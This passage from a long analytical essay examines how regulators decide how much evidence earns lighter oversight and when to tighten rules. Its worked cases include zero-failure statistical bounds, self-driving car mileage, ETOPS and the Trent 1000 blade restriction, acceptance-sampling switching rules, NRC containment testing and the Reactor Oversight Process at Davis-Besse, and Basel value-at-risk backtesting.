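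Regulators should punish cheating, but they should fix the other two failures with a better test. Cheating can be hard to tell from optimisation, as the truck engines show. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, argues that the engine makers met the EPA's standards precisely, using the agency's own tests and electronic controls it had approved. But American law does not require proof that software detected a test. A control that weakens the emission system in normal driving counts as a defeat device unless an exception applies, such as protecting the engine from damage. Manufacturers must also describe and justify every such control when applying for approval. These rules are meant to keep emissions in normal use consistent with the test results, according to a 2002 federal ruling in the Environmental Law Reporter. Highway driving is normal use for a heavy truck, so the EPA had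 the better case.

### Whether prescribed steps would have worked better

Telling firms what to install, instead of what result to achieve, would not necessarily prevent these scandals, because firms can also follow prescribed steps on paper only. Suppose the EPA had required urea injection instead of limiting emissions. Audi's larger engines already had it, so an inspector would have found the right equipment under the bonnet while the software injected too little fluid. Researchers who measured the exhaust on the road would have had no legal limit to compare it with. The EPA could have prescribed the dose of fluid too, but checking the dose on the road is no easier than checking the exhaust.

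The Regulatory Review essay acknowledges that firms can game any kind of rule, but suggests that performance standards may make gaming more likely because they give firms more freedom in how they comply. That is plausible. A university team exposed Volkswagen's cheating by taking its own exhaust measurements, and gaming is harder to find where outsiders cannot do the same.

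## Deciding how much evidence earns lighter rules

A firm that passes a well-designed test once may still be unsafe over the next ten years, so before lightening a rule, a regulator has to decide how many good results to require. That number depends mostly on how rare the failure is.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a tank has the same probability, p, of leaking each year, whether or not it has leaked before. The probability of n years without a leak is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean record unlikely, so such a record is evidence against a high p. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give n years without a leak less than 5 percent of the time. The highest remaining p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

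Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this bound to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can be 95 percent confident that the complication rate is below about 3 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 operations are too few to show that.

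The bound is easiest to use on a common precursor. Suppose a regulator will inspect a firm's tanks less often if the firm shows that valves turn damp in fewer than 2 percent of tank-years. A tank-year is one tank in use for one year. Setting 3/n equal to 0.02 gives n = 150 tank-years, so a firm with 50 tanks needs three years with no damp valves.

Now suppose the regulator wants fewer than one rupture that could poison a town's water per 100,000 tank-years. The required record is 300,000 tank-years, which would take the same firm 6,000 years to collect. A national industry with 30,000 tanks could collect it in ten years, but that record would be weak evidence about any one firm.

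Requiring a perfect record also often excludes good firms. A firm whose valves turn damp in 1 percent of tank-years, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 150 tank-years without a damp valve. The regulator can allow for this by accepting one or two failures over a longer record. With one failure the bound is about 4.7/n, so a firm with one damp valve in 237 tank-years would also qualify.

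Some statisticians dislike the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people usually know something about a risk before they start counting, and should use it. It also warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in a later decision. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. These are good objections if a doctor is choosing between two treatments and wants the best estimate for each. A regulator granting relief is in a different position, because the firm gains from an optimistic starting assumption and the public suffers if it is wrong. But the bound does put small firms at a disadvantage, since a firm with five tanks needs 30 years to earn what an equally careful firm with 50 tanks earns in three.

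### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND. They asked how many miles the cars would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers in the United States. To convert miles into time, they assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

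| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far without causing a death.

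Kalra and Paddock expected real self-driving cars to have some fatal crashes. They calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure that rate to within 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 500 years. The human death rate also changes over time. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

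Their fleet was larger than any they knew of at the time. At the same pace, 2,000 cars would drive 275 million miles in under eight months. But a company needs permission before it can run 2,000 cars on public roads, so this evidence arrives too late to inform that decision.

A regulator could rely on crash rates instead, because a company can measure them early. That assumes crash rates predict death rates for self-driving cars as they do for human drivers. A self-driving car might avoid most minor collisions and still make a rare, fatal mistake that no human would. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and a comparison that Kalra and Paddock cite found that they might have fewer crashes involving only property damage than human drivers, but it was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

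One criticism of the calculation is that it assumes nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues argues that a developer builds up some confidence before the first public mile, so the useful question is how much safe driving adds to it. This is more realistic, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting confidence.

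### Why testing is not enough for critical software

Regulators had met this difficulty earlier with aircraft software. The usual requirement for critical systems on airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less strict than it sounds, because 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one failure.

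They then asked what an observer can conclude from a test with no failures. If the observer knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, then under their assumptions the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for the next 1,000. To have even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without one, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine.

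The formula is a useful check on regulatory relief in general. For the firm that earned a four-year seal interval with ten leak-free years, it gives a 10/14, or 71 percent, chance of getting through the next four years without a leak. That estimate assumes no other information, and an engineer who knows the seals may reasonably be more confident.

In that case, though, the record adds little to the confidence the engineer already had. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

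When testers fix each fault as it appears, they tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix improves reliability less. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, and 1/70 after 130. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of their faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

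Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers should avoid relying on software for such extreme reliability. British nuclear guidelines took this approach by assuming that safety software fails at least once in every 10,000 times it is called on. By the 3/n bound, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure could support a claim that the software fails no more often than that. The plant also needs separate safety mechanisms, and its safety depends on the software and those mechanisms not failing together.

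### Relief that works: long flights on two engines

Aviation regulators used similar reasoning to lighten a prescriptive rule. For decades, American airlines had to keep twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft with reliable engines, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. Rules issued in 2007 made longer diversions possible. These extended operations, known as ETOPS, let airlines fly twin-engine aircraft on more direct routes across oceans and polar regions. By 2014 the Boeing 787 had approval for 330 minutes, which Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018) describes as five and a half hours on a single engine.

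The relief depends on how often engines shut down in flight. US regulations set the following limits on that rate for each combination of aircraft and engine, measured across all such aircraft worldwide.

| Permitted diversion time | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, falling to 0.02 once airlines have made the required fixes | One in 20,000 hours, then one in 50,000 |
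| Over 120 and up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | One in 50,000 hours |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 | One in 100,000 hours |

To approve an airframe-engine combination on its service record, the FAA normally wants at least 250,000 engine-hours. If there were no shutdowns in those hours, the upper bound on the shutdown rate would be 0.012 per 1,000 hours, close to the strictest limit. A manufacturer can instead put a new aircraft through much heavier testing before it enters service, as Boeing did with the 777 in 1995.

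Airlines have to earn permission too. An airline must track its engine shutdown rate over a rolling 12 months and, if the rate passes a set level, investigate the cause and report to the FAA within 30 days. It needs two years' experience of ETOPS at 180 minutes or more, including a year at 240, before it can fly more than 240 minutes from an airport.

The 60-minute rule guarded against losing both engines far from land, which is far too rare to measure. A single shutdown is a precursor that is common enough to count. At the strictest rate, a twin has one shutdown in about 50,000 flight-hours, and the chance that the other engine then stops during a 330-minute diversion is about 5.5 in 100,000. Multiplying the two gives roughly one double failure in a billion flight-hours, in the part of the flight furthest from an airport. Showing that rate directly would take nearly three billion flight-hours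 without a double failure. But the single shutdown rate can be shown with 300,000 engine-hours without a shutdown, which 200 aircraft flying 12 hours a day would collect in about two months.

But engineers may multiply the two engines' failure probabilities only if the engines fail independently. In 2018 the FAA learned that certain Rolls-Royce engines on the 787 might not fail independently.

### The 787 restriction

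In December 2017 two Air New Zealand 787s had engine trouble after leaving Auckland, according to New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC. One crew shut the engine down, the other reduced its thrust, and both aircraft returned safely. The engines were Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 Package Cs, and the FAA knew of several failures in that group over about a year. Inspectors had also found many cracked blades.

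FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains what Rolls-Royce then found. At high thrust and certain temperatures and altitudes, air flowing through the engine made one set of compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency. The vibration gradually weakened the metal until a blade could break. When one engine stops in cruise, pilots normally raise the other to the highest thrust it can sustain, which put it in the condition most likely to break it, and on a long diversion they may hold it there for hours.

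The directive took effect on 17 April 2018. It cut the maximum diversion time to 140 minutes for 787s with a Package C engine that had made 300 or more flights, and it banned ETOPS for three versions of the engine. Aircraft whose engines both had new or refurbished blades could keep flying under the old limits until the engines reached 300 flights. The FAA did not ask for public comments first, and it gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. The problem affected about 262 aircraft and 21 airlines worldwide, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018).

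Regulators tightened the rule because of precursors and a physical explanation, although no 787 had lost both Trent engines in flight. The permitted shutdown rates do not appear in the directive. Waiting for the worldwide shutdown rate to cross its limit might have taken too long, because that rate comes mostly from ordinary flights and is a poor guide to how an engine behaves after hours of maximum thrust.

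The solution was a redesigned blade. EASA (2019), the European aviation regulator, exempted engines built with the new blades from its inspection directive, while engines with the old blades still had to be inspected. According to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement*, the new blades also allow flights up to the full 330 minutes from a diversion airport. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG* (2020) requires an airline to check the remaining engine within five flights if the other has lost power below 28,000 feet.

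ETOPS therefore mostly deserves its reputation as relief that works. Its shutdown limits are based on the right precursor, but they could not reveal that one failure made another more likely. The system also relied on a manufacturer that investigated its own failures and passed on bad news, and on a regulator that could restrict flights at once.

### Whose record it is

ETOPS approval applies to one combination of aircraft and engine, and to the airline flying it. The evidence behind an approval is strong for that product, but the manufacturer has to start again with a new design. A regulator could instead count the evidence towards a whole family of similar designs, or towards the firm that makes them.

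A defect in one engine is a good reason to inspect related engines, but a clean record is a much weaker reason to skip those inspections, because a fault may lie in whatever differs between the engines. When engineers found the same vibration in Package B, a related group of Trent 1000 engines, the FAA (2019) restricted ETOPS for 787s that used them.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why one software product's record is poor evidence about another. A regulator who judges a new program by the record of older ones may have too few older programs to draw on, or may be wrong to group the new one with them. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini ask, for example, whether software that lands an aircraft is similar to software that controls it in flight.

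Their estimate for a firm's record is also discouraging. If all n products made with a developer's method have succeeded, and an observer starts with no other information, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the eleventh product fails. A regulator might accept that risk for a fitness app but would not accept it for a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

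The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to grant relief to firms anyway. It normally reviews medical devices one at a time, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker updates every few weeks. In 2017 the FDA started the Software Precertification pilot with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. It planned to examine how each company develops and monitors its software, and to judge the company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and proactive culture. A company that did well could then sell lower-risk software after a shorter review, or none, while the FDA tracked how its products performed in use.

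The pilot ended in September 2022 without producing a working programme. The FDA concluded that it could not implement the approach unless Congress changed the law. The statute focuses on the safety and effectiveness of each device, so the agency could not judge the company that makes it instead. It also could not make participants provide information beyond what the law already required.

The pilot therefore failed for legal reasons and did not settle whether a good company reliably makes safe products. The FDA would also have judged companies partly on their culture and procedures, which are evidence about process. To base relief on results, it would have needed data on how each company's earlier products had performed, which a firm new to medical software does not have.

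### What has to stay the same

Relying on a product's or firm's track record means assuming that the product or firm, and the conditions in which people use it, have not changed since the record began.

Software constantly breaks the first assumption. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that it could make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to be sure of a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by it. Strictly, then, a self-driving car that gets a major software update after 200 million clean miles has to rebuild much of its record. AI developers have the same problem when they replace one model with another.

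A product's safety record may not apply when the conditions of use change, even if the product stays the same. If a car has driven only in Arizona, its record is little evidence of how it will handle snow. The Trent engines built up their record mostly in normal cruise, but the 330-minute limit depended on how they would perform at high thrust for hours after another engine had failed.

ETOPS handles product changes by tying approval to a list of required parts, maintenance and procedures, so an aircraft that departs from the list no longer benefits from the record. Littlewood and Strigini describe a slower alternative for simple systems, in which a manufacturer makes one small improvement at a time and leaves each in service long enough to collect a convincing record. They doubt that this works for complex software, where after many fixes the next one can be as likely to do harm as good.

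## Rules that lighten and tighten at fixed triggers

FAA officials restricted the 787 on their own judgement, without waiting for its engine shutdown rate to cross the ETOPS limit. Some regimes give officials less discretion, because their rules fix in advance what earns lighter oversight and what ends it. Buyers and regulators have written such rules for factory goods, nuclear plants and banks.

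### Sampling a supplier's goods

A company that buys valve seals by the million tests a random sample from each lot (a batch from one production run) instead of every seal, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defects in the sample. The best-known American rules for this are in the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), also called MIL-STD-105E. The military has since cancelled the standard, according to the forum page *MIL-STD-105E Sample Size*, but the international standard ISO 2859-1 works in nearly the same way.

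Every supplier starts on normal inspection. If two of any five or fewer consecutive lots fail, the buyer must switch to tightened inspection, which allows fewer defects in a sample. Normal inspection resumes after five lots in a row pass. To earn reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples, a supplier must pass ten lots in a row on normal inspection, have few enough defects across the ten samples combined, and keep production steady. One failed lot, one borderline lot or an interruption in production ends reduced inspection. ISO 2859-1 replaces the ten-lot condition with a running score that must reach 30, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

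Suppose a tank maker buys seals and considers a defect rate of 0.25 percent acceptable. Under one plan for that rate, in a US regulation reposted by the website CustomsMobile, the maker samples 500 seals and accepts the lot if it finds three defects or fewer. Suppose also that tightened inspection allows two defects in 500. Under reduced inspection, the maker samples only 200 seals, treats two or three defects as borderline and rejects the lot if it finds four or more.

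| Lots | Inspection | Defects in each sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Normal | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 | All pass, so reduced inspection starts with lot 11 |
| 11 to 14 | Reduced | 0, 0, 1, 0 | All pass |
| 15 | Reduced | 2 | Passes as a borderline lot, so normal inspection returns |
| 16 to 18 | Normal | 5, 1, 4 | Lots 16 and 18 fail, so tightened inspection starts with lot 19 |
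| 19 to 21 | Tightened | 1, 2, 3 | Lot 21 fails, though it would have passed on normal inspection |
| 22 to 26 | Tightened | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | Five passes in a row, so normal inspection returns with lot 27 |

The supplier lost reduced inspection because of one borderline lot and now needs ten more good lots to regain it. If five lots had failed on tightened inspection, the buyer would have stopped sampling until the supplier corrected the cause, then resumed on tightened inspection. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later Department of Defense standard, requires the supplier to correct the cause even before it returns from tightened to normal inspection.

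Anyone with the tally can apply most of these rules. The buyer can refuse reduced inspection to a supplier that qualifies, or end it whenever other conditions warrant, but it cannot overlook two failed lots.

The triggers respond quickly because defects are common enough to count. A supplier with 0.25 percent defective seals fails about 4 percent of its lots on normal inspection, and in any five lots it has a 1.4 percent chance of the two failures that lead to tightened inspection. If its defect rate rises to 1 percent, it fails about 73 percent of its lots, and the chance that the buyer tightens inspection within three lots is 83 percent.

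Reduced inspection weakens that protection. At a defect rate of 1 percent, a sample of 200 has a 59 percent chance of containing the two defects that end reduced inspection. But the buyer accepts any lot whose sample has three defects or fewer, so it accepts 86 percent of lots with this defect rate, compared with 27 percent on normal inspection. The trigger therefore mainly protects the buyer from the lots that come after the first bad one.

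The Department of Defense limits its sampling plans to acceptable defect rates of 0.01 percent or more, and considers the plans unsuitable where a manufacturer can reach defect rates of a few parts per million. At 0.01 percent, a sample of 500 has only a 5 percent chance of containing a defect. Rejected lots would then be so rare that the buyer would learn very little from counting them.

### Leak tests on reactor buildings

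A nuclear reactor sits inside a containment, a sealed building meant to hold in radioactive material if the core is damaged. Operators test the whole building by filling it with compressed air and measuring how much escapes. They also test the seals where cables pass through the wall and the valves that close off its pipes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to set the test schedule for every plant, including three whole-building tests every ten years.

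According to a standard published by the American National Standards Institute, in 1995 the NRC kept the old test schedule as Option A and added Option B, under which the time between tests depends on the results. Operators can choose either option under the NRC's *Primary Reactor Containment Leakage Testing for Water-Cooled Power Reactors* (2011), usually called Appendix J.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, sets out the detailed rules for Option B in a guideline, which NEI (2007) revised to allow longer intervals. Operators start by testing each valve and cable seal every 30 months. After two good tests in a row, they can lengthen the interval, to as much as ten years for a cable seal. A part that fails a test returns to the 30-month schedule until the operator has found and fixed the cause and built up a good record again. For the whole building, two good tests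 in a row allow a ten-year interval, which later versions of the guideline extended to fifteen years. After a failure, the operator must pass another whole-building test within four years to regain the long interval. The operator keeps the records and sets its own intervals within these limits, so the NRC does not have to make a new decision each time an interval is lengthened or shortened.

Passing two tests is weak evidence that a valve is reliable, since a valve with a one-in-five chance of failing each test passes two in a row 64 percent of the time. The case for less frequent testing therefore depends less on the test record than on how little harm a leak usually does. A leaking valve releases radioactive material only if the core is damaged while the valve leaks. The NRC calculated that cutting whole-building tests from three to one every ten years would cause an "imperceptible" increase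 in risk and save about 83 percent of the remaining testing costs. It also found that valve tests, which are cheaper and more frequent, identify the vast majority of leaks.

Longer test intervals also delay the trigger. If a leak starts at a random moment, it goes unnoticed for an average of 15 months when tests are 30 months apart and five years when they are ten years apart. That delay is tolerable for one valve among many, but it would not be justified for a part whose failure alone could cause an accident.

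### Coloured findings at nuclear plants

The NRC also uses triggers to decide how closely to inspect each plant. Its Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000 and replaced a system of periodic assessments that had seemed inconsistent and highly subjective. Two or more resident inspectors work at every plant, other NRC staff visit, and operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as how often the reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Staff give each finding and indicator a colour: Green for very low safety significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high.

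The colours place the plant in one column of a table called the Action Matrix. These are the thresholds in NRC's May 2026 manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator discovered itself | The baseline inspections that every plant receives |
| 2 | One or more other White results | Inspectors review the operator's analysis of the causes |
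| 3 | One Yellow result | A deeper inspection, in which the NRC checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | A broad inspection, an outside review of safety culture, written commitments and a meeting with the NRC's commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can run the plant safely | An order to shut down |

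Column 1 is the normal state, and a clean record earns nothing lighter. A bad finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors reported it to the operator, even if staff decide its colour months later. The operator can appeal, but the finding still counts in the meantime.

A plant cannot leave a column just by waiting, because a finding stays open until a follow-up inspection confirms that the operator has dealt with it. If a White indicator returns to Green before that inspection, the NRC opens a matching White finding to keep the plant in its column. A plant in Column 4 must also fulfil its written commitments, and inspectors can continue some of the extra oversight for two years afterwards. Staff can depart from the table only if the agency's executive director approves and tells the commissioners.

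Few reactors are placed in the higher columns. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in Column 1 and the other five were in Column 2, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

### What the colours missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's lid, which was made of six-inch-thick carbon steel. At the hole, only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurised cooling water. The lining was not designed to do this and had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

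Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid and eaten away the steel, probably over several years. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had consistently rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer during those years. As a result, the NRC did fewer inspections there and asked fewer questions.

Resident inspectors had seen boric acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with the acid. They did not know these could be signs of a serious problem, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised the danger. The NRC had known for years that boric acid could corrode steel and that tubes of this kind could crack, but treated neither as an immediate concern.

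The agency had a second chance in August 2001. Inspections had found large cracks at a plant in South Carolina, and the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until a refuelling shutdown the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close FirstEnergy's plant, but settled on a mid-February 2002 shutdown. The GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the risk estimate behind that decision. The estimate understated the danger, yet the risk it gave still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts.

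According to Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC announced its top rating for Davis-Besse in April 2002, on the same day that it reported how badly corrosion had reduced the plant's safety margins (*Rapid Regulator Response*, 2016).

The Action Matrix counts only problems that somebody has recognised and recorded. At Davis-Besse the precursors were visible, but nobody recorded them as a finding, and the plant's good rating made it less likely that anyone would. A supplier on reduced inspection is also less likely to be caught, because a smaller sample detects fewer of its bad lots. The tank maker can calculate the chance of missing a bad lot, so it knows how much protection it has given up. The NRC had no such figure for corrosion that its inspectors did not know to look for.

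GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to spot early signs of declining safety. The NRC disagreed, arguing that doing so would draw it into managing the plants. But it now looks for patterns among minor findings. Under its manual, a plant has a "cross-cutting theme" if at least 20 findings in a year involve human performance, or at least 12 involve how the plant identifies and fixes its own problems. The theme brings no extra inspection at first, but becomes a formal issue if it appears in three assessments in a row.

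An NRC review found that, within the next year, plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to decline in performance and move out of Column 1, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to core damage. But the thresholds are high, and plants have exceeded them only 12 times since 2015, according to NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). The test used before 2015, which required only four findings in a year with the same specific cause, would have flagged 89 cases, but half of them lasted for only one assessment, and the NRC accepted fewer warnings to reduce false alarms.

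### The changes of 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to make its inspections more efficient, and President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. The commissioners approved two changes to the Action Matrix in January 2026, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

White findings that operators discover themselves no longer move a plant out of Column 1, although inspectors still check the repair. This change is easy to defend because an employee can report a damp patch without moving the plant out of Column 1. NRC staff estimated that operators had discovered about a fifth of the White findings in the previous ten years. They also conceded that the change could mask a decline at a plant with several self-discovered findings.

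The other change is harder to justify. Previously, three White results in the same area of performance put a plant in Column 3. Now a plant can get any number of White results and stay in Column 2. Staff argued that no plant had reached Column 3 this way since 2015. Commissioner Bradley Crowell voted against the change, writing in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* that the lack of such cases might mean the programme was working.

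Crowell has the better argument. If no plant has met the condition in ten years, dropping it would have saved no inspections in that time. Dropping the condition can save effort only when a plant does collect three White findings, which is when the NRC would want to inspect more closely. Staff replied that they could still depart from the table for such a plant, but that turns a fixed trigger back into a matter of judgement.

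In March 2026 the commissioners also approved a cut of about 38 percent in baseline inspection hours. The baseline had fallen only slightly since 2000, from 2,165 hours a year at each site to 2,012, according to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The cut would bring it to about 1,250. Staff based it on the industry's record over 25 years:

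- The yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60 percent.
- Unplanned shutdowns have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the programme's first five years.
- Findings above Green have been about 70 percent rarer since 2015 than before, though part of that fall came from changes in how the NRC rates security problems.

This is good evidence that the industry as a whole has improved, but much weaker evidence about any one plant, as staff acknowledged of the first trend. Even so, the lighter baseline applies to every plant.

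The NRC sends a team to inspect how well plants find and fix their own problems, a weakness at Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy repeatedly misidentified the source of the acid. The commissioners kept this inspection but reduced it to every three years, with two inspectors instead of four and a narrower scope, according to *Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC slides by Obadina and Siwy. In 2023 the commissioners had refused to reduce it from every two years to every three.

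The NRC also raised the threshold for recording minor findings, effective 18 May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency therefore expects fewer Green findings. Cross-cutting themes depend on the number of findings, so a plant could reach the theme thresholds of 20 or 12 less often without becoming safer. The commissioners have asked staff to reconsider those theme thresholds.

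### Counting a bank's bad days

Banks must hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and currencies they trade. Regulators let some banks calculate the amount with their own models. The model produces a value at risk, here a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A model that understates risk lowers the bank's capital requirement, so supervisors have to check it.

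The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, published the check in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). The bank compares each day's result with the model's figure for that day. It then counts the exceptions, the days when it lost more than the model's figure, over the previous 250 trading days (about a year). A sound model should have two or three. The count puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the multiplier that supervisors apply to the model's risk figure to get the capital requirement.

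The original multipliers below come from AcadiFi's *How does VaR backtesting work under Basel*, a study aid for finance exams, and the current ones come from the Basel Committee.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Original multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow, now called amber | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

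The error rates of these triggers are known, unlike those of the NRC's colours. If a sound model has a 1 percent chance of an exception each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chances of zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2 percent, so in any one year a sound model has a 10.8 percent chance of a penalty. It also has about one chance in 4,000 of landing in the red zone that year. Over ten years, its chance of at least one penalty is about 68 percent.

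By the same calculation, a poor model whose losses exceed its figure on 2 percent of days, twice as often as they should, has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. If losses exceed the figure three times as often as they should, the chance is still 13 percent.

Moving the trigger reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Only more evidence reduces both.

| Trigger | Sound model penalised | Poor model (2 percent) passes |
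|---|---|---|
| 3 exceptions in 250 days | 46% | 12% |
| 5 exceptions in 250 days (the Basel rule) | 11% | 44% |
| 7 exceptions in 250 days | 1.4% | 76% |
| 15 exceptions in 1,000 days | 8% | 10% |

The test in the last row looks best, but it needs four years of data, and a bank can do a lot of damage with a bad model in that time. The Basel Committee chose a short window with graduated penalties, which start at about 13 percent more capital for a fifth exception and rise to a third more in the red zone. In the middle zone, the Saudi central bank (SAMA) encourages a bank to explain its results before the supervisor acts, according to its *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*. That is sensible, since about one in nine sound models ends up there each year.

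The count also ignores the size of each loss. A loss just over the model's figure and a loss twenty times larger each count as one exception, although only the second could ruin the bank. A bank can also leave the red zone simply by waiting, because each exception drops out of the count after 250 days, whereas at a nuclear plant somebody has to inspect the repair before oversight is relaxed.

The Basel Committee has since replaced the scheme around the test. Capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which does take the size of losses into account. The test still counts exceptions to a value at risk over 250 days, with the same boundaries between zones, so its error rates are unchanged. The new multipliers are all half the old ones, so the penalties are the same in proportion. The main addition is a separate test for each trading desk. A desk with more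 than 12 exceptions in a year loses permission to use its model, and the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulators' standard formula. Countries have adopted the new rules at different times.

### Which failures a trigger can catch

| Scheme | Starting state | What earns relief | What tightens the rule | How quickly | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Normal inspection | Ten good lots in a row, with few defects and steady production | Two failed lots in five; one bad lot ends reduced inspection | From the next lot | The count, though the buyer can refuse relief |
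| Leak tests, Option B | A test of each valve every 30 months | Two good tests in a row | One failed test | As soon as a test fails, but the next test may be years away | The operator, within limits the NRC accepts |
| Reactor Oversight Process | Baseline inspection | A repair that inspectors have confirmed, which returns the plant to the baseline | A White, Yellow or Red result | From the start of the quarter | NRC staff, who choose the colour |
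| Bank backtesting | The lowest multiplier | Old exceptions dropping out of the count | A fifth exception in 250 days | At the next quarterly count | The supervisor, who can listen to the bank's explanation |

Triggers work best on failures that are frequent, visible and small. Failures must be frequent because a count that is nearly always zero cannot distinguish a good firm from a bad one. Bank losses come every few months, yet one year of data still lets 44 percent of the poor models through. Failures must be small because the public has to live through several of them before the rule tightens. Two bad lots of seals from a tank maker are tolerable, and five bad days at a bank usually are too, but nobody would wait for a second reactor accident before tightening the rules.

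So a rule for rare disasters has to count precursors. ETOPS counts single engine shutdowns, which are hard to hide or overlook. The rust and clogged monitors at Davis-Besse were also precursors, but only someone who knew what they meant would have noticed the problem. Adding a lower threshold to the Action Matrix would not have helped, because there was no finding to count. Better training for inspectors might have helped, as might more inspections at a plant the NRC had already judged a good performer.

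## How firms behave under lighter oversight

The switching rules for sampled goods assume that a supplier on reduced inspection keeps making seals as carefully as before. But the supplier knows that the buyer now checks fewer of them. It may work harder, because one bad lot would end the reduced inspection, or it may let its standards slip, because the buyer is less likely to notice. Economic theory gives some support to the first prediction, while the best evidence for the second comes from inspectors and auditors who returned after years away.

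### Why a firm might comply when the fine is small

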